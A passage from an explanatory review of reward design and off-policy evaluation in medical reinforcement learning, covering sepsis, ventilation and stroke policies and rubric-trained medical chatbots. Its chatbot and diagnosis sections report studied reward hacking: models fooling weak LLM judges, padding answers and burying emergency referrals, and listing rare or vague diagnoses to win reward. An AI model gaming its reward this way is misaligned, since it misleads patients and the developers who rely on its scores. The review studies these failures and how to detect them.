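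| medR (GPT-4 version) | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

To put all the policies on one scale, Xu and colleagues scored them with another reward, written by the language model DeepSeek-R1, so these values do not measure survival. That reward was not used in training, which prevents the most obvious circularity, but it may well give high scores to the same kind of healthy-looking measurements as medR. The sepsis results suggest that it does, because a policy trained on SOFA alone scored almost as well as medR, with overlapping 95% intervals. In kidney replacement, which had only 857 patients, medR and survival-only training scored almost the same.

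The researchers also report that their sepsis policy matched clinicians' treatment of survivors 27.7% of the time, compared with 25.4% for the survival-only policy. A policy can match clinicians more often without saving more patients. Neither comparison supports the claim that survival is a worse training signal if the goal is still survival.

The way medR chooses its measurements also has a practical weakness. The language model is instructed to exclude any that closely follow treatment, to prevent reward hacking. But the final list for sepsis includes mean blood pressure and SOFA, both of which change when a clinician starts a vasopressor.

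### Learning a reward from discharge summaries

When a patient leaves hospital or dies, a doctor writes a summary of what happened. The summary often includes details that a survival label leaves out, such as whether the patient's kidneys recovered or whether she went home. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* describes a method, CN-PR, that turns these summaries into a reward.

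A language model gives each summary a score from 1 to 5. Deaths receive 1 or 2, depending on whether the decline was rapid and possibly avoidable or prolonged and largely irreversible. Survivors receive 3 for severe lasting problems, 4 for partial recovery and 5 for a good recovery. The model also rates how much information the summary contains about sepsis treatment. Three clinicians independently scored 150 summaries, and the model's scores matched theirs about as closely as theirs matched one another's (weighted kappa 0.910 and 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

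The researchers then compare pairs of patients with different scores. A neural network assigns a reward to every combination of patient state and treatment, and R is the sum of these rewards over a patient's stay. The basic model for the probability that patient i had the better course than patient j is

P(i better than j) = exp(Rᵢ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)]

If the totals are 2 and 1, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until patients with higher scores usually have higher totals. It gives more weight to pairs whose scores differ more and whose summaries contain more information about sepsis care.

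This scheme ranks every survivor above every patient who died. But the training treats a step from 2 to 3, which separates death from survival, as no larger than a step from 4 to 5, which separates partial from good recovery. When the network cannot get every comparison right, it may predict deaths less accurately in order to predict the quality of recovery better. Some patients might accept that balance, but it was the researchers who chose the equal steps.

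The researchers applied CN-PR to 25,370 intensive care stays. They argue that the policies' estimated values cannot be compared directly because each policy was trained on a different reward. Instead, they measured how far clinicians' treatment differed from each policy's recommendations and whether patients with larger differences did worse. The association with death was about as strong for CN-PR (0.48) as for a survival reward or a reward based on SOFA and lactate (both about 0.50). CN-PR had the strongest associations with days free of organ support and with how quickly shock resolved. The policies ranked in the same order in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, although the associations were weaker.

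These associations have an alternative explanation. CN-PR recommends less treatment for patients who appear mildly ill. If doctors gave such a patient high doses because of something missing from the records, her treatment would differ greatly from the policy's recommendation, and she would also be more likely to do badly. A policy that recommended no treatment for anyone could show the same pattern. The researchers adjusted for age, SOFA, lactate and several other measures of initial illness, but not for later deterioration. They also found only weak associations with a random policy, which is reassuring about the calculation. However, this does not rule out the alternative explanation, because a random policy does not consistently recommend low doses.

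The same problem can affect the reward, since the network's input includes the treatment as well as the patient's state. In patients with SOFA scores below 5, the learned reward consistently penalised higher doses of fluid and vasopressor. High doses may be unnecessary for such patients, or doctors may have reserved them for the ones who were about to get worse. A discharge summary cannot show which explanation is right, because its author describes a single course of treatment and already knows the outcome. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence shows association rather than cause.

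### Restricting the reward to what the records can test

Because these policies are hard to evaluate, developers could use only rewards whose policies they can check. Prasad and colleagues call such rewards *admissible* if the policies also perform reasonably close to past practice. They tested the idea on artificial problems and used it to help design a reward for weaning patients off mechanical ventilators, which has to combine several clinical aims into one number.

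Suppose one set of weights leads to a policy that removes the breathing tube at a stage when clinicians did so in 300 of 1,000 similar patients, and another leads to removal at a stage when they did so in only four of 1,000. The records contain some evidence about the first policy and almost none about the second, so only the first set of weights could be admissible. Developers could apply the same test to a reward that combines survival with proxies, after deciding how much survival they would trade for the other aims.

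The restriction would exclude early removal of the tube if doctors had almost never tried it, even if it saved lives. If doctors removed the tube early only in patients who looked unusually strong, and nobody recorded that impression, data from 300 such patients could give a precise but badly wrong estimate.

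## What do medical chatbots learn when a checklist is the reward?

Intensive care records show what happened to a patient after a policy chose the doses, but often nobody records whether a medical chatbot's reader followed its advice or recovered. Many developers therefore base the reward on the answer itself. They use a *rubric*, a weighted checklist of what a good answer to a particular question should contain or avoid. A second language model, the *judge*, checks each answer against the rubric.

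### From a checklist to a reward

In reinforcement learning terms, the chatbot is the policy, the conversation so far is the state, and the whole answer is the action. One round of rubric-based training has four steps:

1. The chatbot writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16.
2. The judge gives a verdict on every criterion for each answer, with gₖ = 1 if criterion k holds and gₖ = 0 if it does not.
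3. A program combines the verdicts into one reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use

   R = [Σ wₖgₖ over desirable features + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) over undesirable ones] / Σ |wₖ|

   where wₖ is the weight of criterion k. R lies between 0 and 1.
4. The training algorithm compares each answer with the others in its group:

   advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

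Training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that earn an above-average reward among the answers to the same question, and less likely to give the others. If all the answers receive the same reward, the chatbot learns nothing from that question.

A checklist score is less directly tied to a patient's outcome than a laboratory value such as lactate, which is measured in the patient after treatment. The score describes a piece of text, so it is a proxy objective but not a surrogate outcome. For a man with chest pain, a high score means better survival only if the judge read the answer correctly, the checklist covered what matters, the man acted on the advice, and the treatment he received worked. The experiments below concern only the judge and the checklist. They used written questions, simulated patients or past cases, and did not measure how the answers affected patients.

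To validate rubric scores with the meta-analytic approach, researchers would need several trials that compare chatbots on both rubric scores and users' health.

### When the judge is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions in two runs that differed only in the judge. One run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both judges with a panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). On the chatbot's answers from before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

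Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge credited but hadn't at the previous check, and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge.

Training with the weak judge helped at first. The chatbot's score on HealthBench, a separate test with physician-written rubrics, rose from 21.4 to 29.3 out of 100 by step 200. It then fell to 27.7 by step 450 while the weak judge's scores kept rising, so a developer who watched only those scores would have had no reason to stop training. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score ended at 31.6.

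The rise from 39% to 65% could have happened without the chatbot getting better at fooling the judge. Once real improvements run out, errors make up more of the newly credited criteria even if the number of errors stays the same. Some of the 15% to 21% may also be the panel's mistakes. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical experts on another set of answers, the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did (80.2 against 80.5, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement).

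Across the medical runs and two similar runs on science questions, 36% of the criteria that the judges wrongly credited had several parts, and the answer met only some of them. For example, a criterion might require advice to stop a drug and call a doctor, but the answer mentions only the call. In another 35% of cases, the judge credited something that the answer never stated. In the other 29%, it accepted a related claim or the right general topic in place of what the criterion required. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

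In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, with a deliberately flawed reward that gave a bonus to answers containing self-praise. The model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to detect the problem without a panel. The chatbot writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In the weak-judge medical run, the likelihood without the rubric came closest to the likelihood with it at step 250, when the panel's score also peaked. The method takes little compute, but it treats answers written to the rubric as the ideal, so it cannot detect that the rubric is incomplete.

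### When the checklist is incomplete

A more accurate judge did not solve the second problem. After training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained chatbot on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained chatbot on 78.4%. Their average ratings, from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
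| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubric weights may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a symptom, a disclaimer or a summary, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, which added about 13.4 points to the average score (0.902 × 14.9). The share of other criteria met fell by 2.0 percentage points, which lowered the score by about 0.2 points. With these weights, even a judge that made no mistakes would have rewarded this trade-off.

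Listing the facts an answer should include is easy, but nobody can list every way the answer might mislead. The chatbot's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. It improved most in the safety disclaimer category, where the share of criteria it met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the panel rated its answers slightly less safe.

This explanation is based on correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training configuration only once. They also told the rubric-free judges to score a long list with several errors lower than a short, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it makes the judges' preference for the shorter answers less surprising. The same trained chatbot lost less on HealthBench questions, where overall quality fell from 4.64 to 4.41.

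### Higher coverage, lower appropriateness

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal in Qwen3-4B, this time measured against physicians' criteria. It uses two scores, both out of 100. *Coverage* is the HealthBench score on criteria written for each question, and is the kind of score that training raises. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria check whether the answer makes the right decision for this user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

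Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria, one of which was to avoid burying the emergency referral in a long text.

In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps. Halving the length limit in training made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1, so length alone does not explain the drop. A penalty for moving away from the original model kept appropriateness at 49.3, but coverage reached only 28.4 at that penalty strength.

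A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both measures. On the physicians' criteria, its agreement with individual physicians was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found a 28-point fall in appropriateness, while two other judges found falls of 8 and 19 points, so the direction of the change is much better established than its size. The result held in all three training runs and in a model with eight billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues also found the weak-judge problem in models of up to 32 billion parameters. No model trained in either paper was as capable as the leading commercial ones, which may already meet more of the difficult criteria.

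### How easy points can outweigh an emergency

Suppose a man writes that he has had crushing chest pain for half an hour. A short answer tells him to call an ambulance. A long answer covers everything except the ambulance. The rubric below is invented:

| Criterion | Points | Group | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | 10 | Emergency | Yes | No |
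| Says it may be a heart attack | 5 | Emergency | Yes | Yes |
| Lists danger signs | 5 | Emergency | Yes | Yes |
| Names other possible causes | 5 | Background | No | Yes |
| Describes hospital tests | 5 | Background | No | Yes |
| Gives advice on diet and exercise | 5 | Background | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 5 | Communication | Yes | Yes |
| **Total, criteria added up** | 40 | | 25 | 30 |
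| **Total, groups must be complete** | 40 | | 25 | 20 |

The ambulance criterion has twice the weight of any other, but three pieces of background information together earn more points. The long answer therefore scores higher when the points are added up, and training makes answers like it more common.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, a different way to combine the same criteria. It sorts them into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. In the example, the long answer loses all the points for the emergency group and scores lower than the short one.

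Grouping also changes what the chatbot gains by improving on one criterion. If the criteria hold independently of one another, the increase in expected reward for each unit of increase in the chance of meeting a criterion is

(group's points / total points) × (chance that all the other criteria in the group hold)

Suppose the chatbot always mentions a heart attack and nearly always lists danger signs, but recommends an ambulance only one time in twenty. As it recommends the ambulance more often, its expected reward rises at a rate of about 20/40 × 1 = 0.50, compared with 10/40 = 0.25 when points are added up. For the danger signs, the rate is 20/40 × 0.05 = 0.025, compared with 5/40 = 0.125. Listing danger signs more often therefore adds little reward until the chatbot also learns to recommend the ambulance.

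### What grouping achieved

ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description with a *failure clause*, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains. The paper compared it with simpler changes to the reward:

| Reward used to train Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
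| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Criteria added up, plus one on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric, plus one on appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, and appropriateness remained well below that of the untrained model. Asking the judge for a single overall score worked about as well, so the gain came from no longer rewarding each criterion separately and does not depend on strict groups.

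The paper presents this as an alternative to Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the checklists leave too much out, but its results support both. Adding one criterion, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, recovered 8.2 points without any grouping. However, the physicians' criteria test for much the same qualities, so part of that gain may come from training the model on what the evaluation measures.

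The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recorded how each edit changed the reward, on a 100-point scale:

| Edit | Added up | Grouped only | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without explaining it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

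Grouping removed the reward for name-dropping, and ProRubric penalised the needless test. But removing the most important advice barely lowered any of the three rewards. When the criteria were simply added up, removing that advice changed the reward less than a harmless paraphrase did. Grouping may not have helped because a group that already fails another criterion has no points left to lose.

Points from some groups can also still make up for failure in another. In one of the paper's examples, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and ProRubric combines 32 criteria into four groups worth 59, 118, 36 and 20 points. An answer that failed only the 59-point emergency group would keep 174 of the 233 points, or 75%. Putting all the criteria into a single group would prevent this, but it brings back the sparse reward problem, since about two-thirds of the sets of sampled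 answers then received identical rewards and the model could learn nothing from them.

*Doctor-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a veto instead. A judge scores each of the chatbot's turns in a conversation with a simulated patient on eight qualities, including safety, accuracy and empathy. If safety falls below a threshold, the reward is −1.0. If reasoning or medical accuracy falls below its threshold, the reward is −0.75. Only answers that pass all three checks receive a weighted sum of their scores. The long answer to the man with chest pain would therefore get −1.0 however much background information it included, provided the judge scored the missing advice to call an ambulance as a safety failure. But among answers that fail the safety check, a slightly unsafe one gets the same reward as a potentially fatal one, so the veto cannot teach the chatbot to prefer the less dangerous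 answer.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also raises the question of whether the rubric needs to be a reward. The researchers trained the model to imitate a published collection of answers, each of which had the highest rubric score among six candidates. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model, and coverage was about the same as with ProRubric, but the score on medical exam questions fell from 65.2 to 59.5. Across appropriateness and coverage, using a rubric to select examples worked better than training the chatbot to maximise the rubric score.

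### Vague diagnoses and long lists

A checklist can be as short as one item, such as whether the correct diagnosis appears in the answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 959 pathology cases. For each case, the model listed up to ten possible diagnoses and requested further tests, and a larger model checked the list against the known diagnosis.

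The researchers found that models gained reward in two ways without reasoning better. The models added rare diseases to every list in case one was correct, and they gave categories so broad that the checking model accepted them as a match for many diseases. Some of the diagnoses were impossible for the patient's sex. In a clinic, a long list can lead to unnecessary tests, and a doctor may not be able to choose a treatment from a vague category.

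To discourage long lists, Hua and colleagues made the reward depend on the correct diagnosis's position i in a list of n:

reward = e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

The reward is zero if the correct diagnosis is missing from the list, and τ sets how much the list's length matters. At τ = 1.5, which the researchers used once test results were available, a correct diagnosis in first place earns 1.00 if it is alone, 0.66 in a list of two and 0.50 in a list of five. With a simple reward of 1 for any list that contained the correct diagnosis, the first list averaged 9.6 entries, close to the maximum, compared with 7.4 under the new reward. The share of lists that contained the correct diagnosis changed little (62.4% and 64.8%), but accuracy after the test results rose from 31.4% to 38.2%.

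Hua and colleagues also subtract 0.3 when the checking model detects gaming. The model looks for diagnoses that contradict the facts of the case and compares each proposed diagnosis with similar diseases that the original doctors considered and rejected. For example, if the patient has follicular lymphoma and the doctors had ruled out mantle cell and marginal zone lymphoma, "B-cell lymphoma" incurs the penalty because it is vague enough to match all three.

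The comparison with rejected diagnoses makes clever use of information that most records leave out, but only 384 of the 959 training cases included such a list. The accuracy figures above come from changing the ranking formula, so they do not show how much the penalty helped. The penalty could also discourage justified caution. When the first biopsy cannot show the type of lymphoma, "B-cell lymphoma, type uncertain" may be the most honest answer, and a model trained to avoid it would have to name a type that the evidence does not yet support.

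## Can hospital records show that a learned policy helps patients?

Doctors cannot judge a treatment policy by reading it, as they can a chatbot's answer, because the policy's value depends on what happens to patients over days of treatment. Off-policy evaluation must estimate that value from records of patients whose clinicians made their own treatment decisions. Two common methods, weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation, can both produce a precise-looking number from very little evidence.

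### Weighted importance sampling

Importance sampling looks for patients whose clinicians happened to do what the policy would have done, and gives their outcomes more weight. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Estimate from the records how often clinicians chose each treatment a in each patient state s. This is the behaviour policy, π_b(a | s).
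2. For every recorded decision, divide the new policy's probability of choosing the same treatment, π(a | s), by π_b(a | s).
3. Multiply these ratios over a patient's whole stay to get the patient's weight, w.
4. Average the patients' total rewards, G, using the weights:

estimate = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

If the policy always picks a single treatment, a patient whose clinicians departed from the policy even once has a weight of zero. Researchers therefore often soften the policy, for example by giving the treatment it picks a probability of 99% and dividing the other 1% among the alternatives.

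Suppose five patients each have three decisions between two treatments. At each decision, the policy chooses its preferred treatment with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01. Clinicians chose each treatment with probability 0.5, except at one of patient A's decisions, where they chose the policy's preferred treatment with probability 0.2. Each time a clinician chose the preferred treatment, the patient's weight is multiplied by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, or by 0.99/0.2 = 4.95 at that one decision of patient A's. Each time a clinician chose the other treatment, the weight is multiplied by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Survival scores +100 and death −100.

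| Patient | Decisions matching the policy | Weight | Share of total weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3, one unusual | 19.41 | 71.0% | Survived |
| B | 3 of 3 | 7.76 | 28.4% | Survived |
| C | 2 of 3 | 0.08 | 0.3% | Died |
| D | 2 of 3 | 0.08 | 0.3% | Died |
| E | 1 of 3 | 0.0008 | under 0.01% | Died |

The estimate is +98.8, equivalent to 99.4% survival, although three of the five patients died. If patient A had also died, the estimate would be −43, or 28% survival. Unweighted importance sampling, which divides by the number of patients instead of the total weight, would give +540, far above the maximum possible reward of 100.

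The *effective sample size* measures how much evidence is left after weighting:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

With equal weights it is the number of patients. Here it is 1.7.

The longer the stay, the less likely it is that a patient's treatment matches the policy throughout. If clinicians had an 80% chance of agreeing with a policy at each of 13 decisions, about 5.5% of stays would match it throughout, or 212 in a group of 3,855 patients. With 60% agreement, about five would. Gottesman and colleagues report an effective sample size of only a few dozen for a sepsis policy in a group of that size. They conclude that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice, because more of the records match a policy that is close to what clinicians already do.

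More recent methods have not removed this limit. Lee (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, tested a language-model policy on the records of 500 sepsis patients. Even after Lee capped extreme ratios at individual decisions, which affected 47% of decisions, the effective sample size was 1.9 and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight.

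The AI Clinician's developers also used weighted importance sampling. In their reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), they accept that the method gives little information about decisions on which the policy and the clinicians differ. Yet those differences are the reason for learning a new policy. The developers add that both the estimate and its confidence interval may be biased.

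### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't need whole stays to match. It estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that follows if a patient in state s receives treatment a now and the policy chooses every later treatment. The steps are:

1. Start with a rough model of Q, such as zero everywhere.
2. For each recorded decision, calculate a target y = r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where r is the recorded reward, s′ the next state and π(s′) the policy's choice in that state.
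3. Fit the model again so that Q(s, a) is close to these targets.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.
5. Average Q(s₀, π(s₀)) over the patients' first recorded states s₀.

Q-learning uses the highest-valued next treatment in its target, while fitted Q-evaluation uses the one the policy would choose.

Suppose a policy gives patients in shock a vasopressor, then stops it if they are stable and continues it if they are not. In the records, 60% of patients who received the drug were stable at the next decision. Survival was 90% among stable patients who were off the drug and 50% among patients who were still in shock and stayed on it. The estimated survival under the policy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%.

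The 90% survival rate may come mostly from patients who became stable without ever needing a vasopressor. The method joins these patients' later history to the early history of sicker patients, which is valid only if the recorded state includes everything in a patient's past that affects the outcome. If only 80% of stable patients who had needed the drug would survive, the correct answer would be 68%. When no patient in the records received the policy's treatment in a given state, the fitted model extrapolates a value.

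Tang and Wiens compared four evaluation methods on a simulated sepsis task and found that fitted Q-evaluation ranked candidate policies most accurately, though it took much more computation. An accurate ranking does not guarantee that any policy's estimated value is accurate. If a method overrates every learned policy by the same amount, it will still pick the best of them, but it may wrongly rate that policy above the clinicians' own treatment decisions.

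Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, show that a fitted model can produce implausibly high estimates. They used records of 19,275 sepsis patients and a reward of ±100 for survival or death, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. The clinicians' treatment was worth about 30. If every patient had survived a stay of average length, 13 steps, the value would have been about 51. A model of how patients respond to treatment gave estimates as high as 70, which would require every patient to survive and the average stay to fall to about seven steps.

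Doubly robust methods combine such a model with importance weights. In the same test, the learned policy scored higher than the clinicians on a weighted doubly robust estimate, and the spread of that estimate was fairly narrow. When Gottesman and colleagues used a weighted method without the model, the spread was larger and the apparent advantage disappeared. They concluded that some of the model's upward bias had carried over into the combined estimate.

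### An accurate estimate of the wrong goal

In both methods, the reward can be any number in the records. If developers base the reward on SOFA and lactate, the methods estimate future SOFA and lactate rewards, and even unlimited records would only make that estimate more precise. In the earlier comparison of two treatments with SOFA rewards and no closing bonus, a perfect evaluation would show that treatment B earns more reward than treatment A, but not that one more patient in every hundred dies with B.

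Developers can avoid this by training a policy on a proxy and then evaluating it with survival as the reward. Xu and colleagues instead scored the medR policies with another reward made from clinical measurements. Survival estimates will usually have much wider uncertainty intervals because they depend on the rare, delayed outcomes that the proxy was chosen to avoid. The wider interval reflects how little information the records contain about survival under the policy.

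### Confounding by severity

Clinicians give more treatment to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die. Gottesman and colleagues use early fluid in sepsis as an example, and invented numbers show how misleading it can be:

| | Deaths with early fluid | Deaths with later fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 4 of 100 (4%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| Severely ill | 144 of 400 (36%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
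| All patients | 148 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 500 (12%) |

Early fluid lowers mortality in both severity groups, but overall mortality is more than twice as high among patients who received it because most of them were severely ill. If the records include severity, an evaluation can compare patients who were similarly ill. But if doctors judged severity partly by something they never recorded, neither importance sampling nor fitted Q-evaluation can correct the resulting bias, which can enter at every decision during a long stay.

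The records must contain the right variables, and the state, which is the summary of the patient that the policy acts on, must preserve them. In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a policy. They repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting points for the clustering. The later policies agreed with the original on 26% of treatments. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. At most one of several conflicting recommendations can be best for a given patient, and the choice here depended on arbitrary details of the clustering.

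Limiting the treatments an algorithm can choose from can also distort its policy. When the same team let an algorithm decide only when to put patients on a ventilator, it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did. The algorithm had learned to identify patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared once the algorithm could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

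An early check on sepsis policies was particularly vulnerable to confounding. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a review, describes how Raghu and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose patients received. Mortality was lowest when the two doses matched. As with the similar check on CN-PR, this pattern could appear even if following the policy did not improve survival.

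### A gain that disappeared in a stroke registry

A large study of stroke patients shows that an estimated improvement can be fragile even with fitted Q-evaluation. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026), who works for a medical AI company, used a Korean registry of patients at 20 hospitals to learn a policy for choosing drugs after a stroke. The policy chose among six options in the acute phase and again at discharge, including anti-clotting drugs with or without a cholesterol-lowering statin. Rhee tested 14 rewards, and the main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted since 2018.

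The outcome was the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. At three months, the standard final reward was

−(Rankin score)/6 − 0.3 if the patient had died + 0.1 if the score was 0 or 1.

Another version also subtracted 0.2 for early neurological deterioration (a clear worsening within 72 hours). With this penalty, fitted Q-evaluation estimated that the learned policy scored 0.0101 higher than the physicians (p = 0.0002).

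Rhee then trained a separate model to predict each patient's Rankin score from baseline features and replaced the score in the reward with the difference between the actual and predicted scores. He did the same for early deterioration. The estimated gain fell to +0.0025 (p = 0.291).

| Final reward | Early deterioration | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 3 months | Not included | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
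| Standard, 3 months | Penalised | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Prognosis subtracted, 3 months | Not included | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| Prognosis subtracted, 3 months | Penalised | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Prognosis subtracted, 3 months | Penalised, prognosis subtracted | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
| Average score subtracted, 1 year | Not included | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
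| Prognosis subtracted, 1 year | Not included | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

The one-year results come from 35,744 patients. Rhee attributes the disappearing gains to *reward-embedded confounding*. In Rhee's account, the Rankin score reflects both how ill patients were at the start and how well treatment worked, so a link between severity and outcome shows up in the evaluation as a benefit of the policy. Subtracting the prognosis is meant to remove that link.

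### Why subtracting prognosis should change nothing

Let X be a patient's baseline features and b(X) the part of the reward that they predict. For any fixed policy π, the value after subtraction is

V′(π) = E[G − b(X)] = V(π) − E[b(X)]

Treatment cannot alter baseline features, so E[b(X)] is the same for every policy. For the learned policy and the physicians' policy, it therefore cancels:

V′(learned) − V′(physicians) = V(learned) − V(physicians)

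If the subtraction raises one policy's value by 0.3, it also raises the other's by 0.3, so the difference between them stays the same. The starting potential in potential-based shaping is harmless for the same reason.

The result holds even when unrecorded severity biases the data. Patients with the same features have the same b(X) whichever treatment they received, so subtracting it changes neither the recorded difference between treatments nor any bias in that difference. The subtraction therefore could not have moved an exact evaluation of two fixed policies from +0.0101 to +0.0025.

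The argument requires the evaluation to use all the features in b(X), but Rhee's prognosis model had 743 features and the policy's state had 421. If some of the features missing from the state influenced both prescribing and recovery, subtracting their effect could remove real confounding. According to the appendix, Rhee removed disability at discharge and length of stay from the state because they come after a treatment decision, but the appendix does not list them among the exclusions from the prognosis model. If that model used them, it subtracted something that acute treatment can change, and may also have removed part of a true benefit.

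### What the fall can reflect

Some of the three-month fall may have occurred because the rewards with prognosis subtracted also leave out the extra penalty for death and the bonus for good recovery. Leaving them out reduces the gap between the best and worst outcomes from 1.4 to 1.0, and a policy that mainly prevented deaths would score lower. But neither one-year reward includes those terms, and the gain disappeared at one year too.

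Rhee also appears to have trained a new policy for each reward. The effective sample size was 0.21% of patients with the standard reward and 2.5% with prognosis subtracted. It is calculated from importance weights, which depend on the treatments the policy and the physicians choose and not on the reward, so it would not have changed if the policy had stayed the same. The larger effective sample size suggests that the new policy was closer to the physicians', which would leave it less room to do better or worse than them.

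Estimation error is probably important as well. Two rewards in the table have the same final reward and differ only in whether the predicted part of the early deterioration penalty is subtracted. That predicted part also depends only on baseline features, so exact training and evaluation would give matching results. The estimates are −0.0065 and +0.0025. The gap of 0.0090 is almost as large as the gain of 0.0101 that Rhee set out to explain. Rhee's test did not find the gap statistically significant (p = 0.279), so it may be partly chance, but that would also make the apparent gain harder to trust.

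A narrower version of Rhee's explanation is plausible. A neural network may adjust for severity imperfectly, and removing most of the variation due to prognosis beforehand would reduce the resulting error. The problem would then be ordinary confounding by severity that the evaluation failed to remove completely, and the reward would not be a separate source of confounding.

The prescribing data fit this reading. Women aged 75 or over had more severe strokes on average than men under 65 and received statins slightly less often (87.5% against 92.0%). Incomplete adjustment would make statins look better than they are. Statins were involved in 57% of the disagreements between the policy and the physicians.

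The p-value of 0.0002 does little to rule out such errors. It comes from 15 evaluations, made by dividing the same patients into five parts with three random seeds. Close agreement among the evaluations shows that the procedure is repeatable, but the p-value would not reveal an error common to all 15.

Rhee also reports an E-value of 18.37 for the same gain. An E-value measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. However, Rhee calculated this one from the gain divided by its standard error, so it grows as the estimate becomes more precise. Counting more of the 15 evaluations as independent raises it to 36 or 302, although the possible confounding stays the same.

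The study is still a useful warning. A developer who had stopped at the standard reward with the deterioration penalty would have found a highly significant improvement among almost 45,000 patients, but reasonable changes to the analysis removed it. A cleaner test would keep both policies fixed, subtract a baseline prediction and evaluate them again. Any change in the difference between the policies would then measure the evaluation's error.

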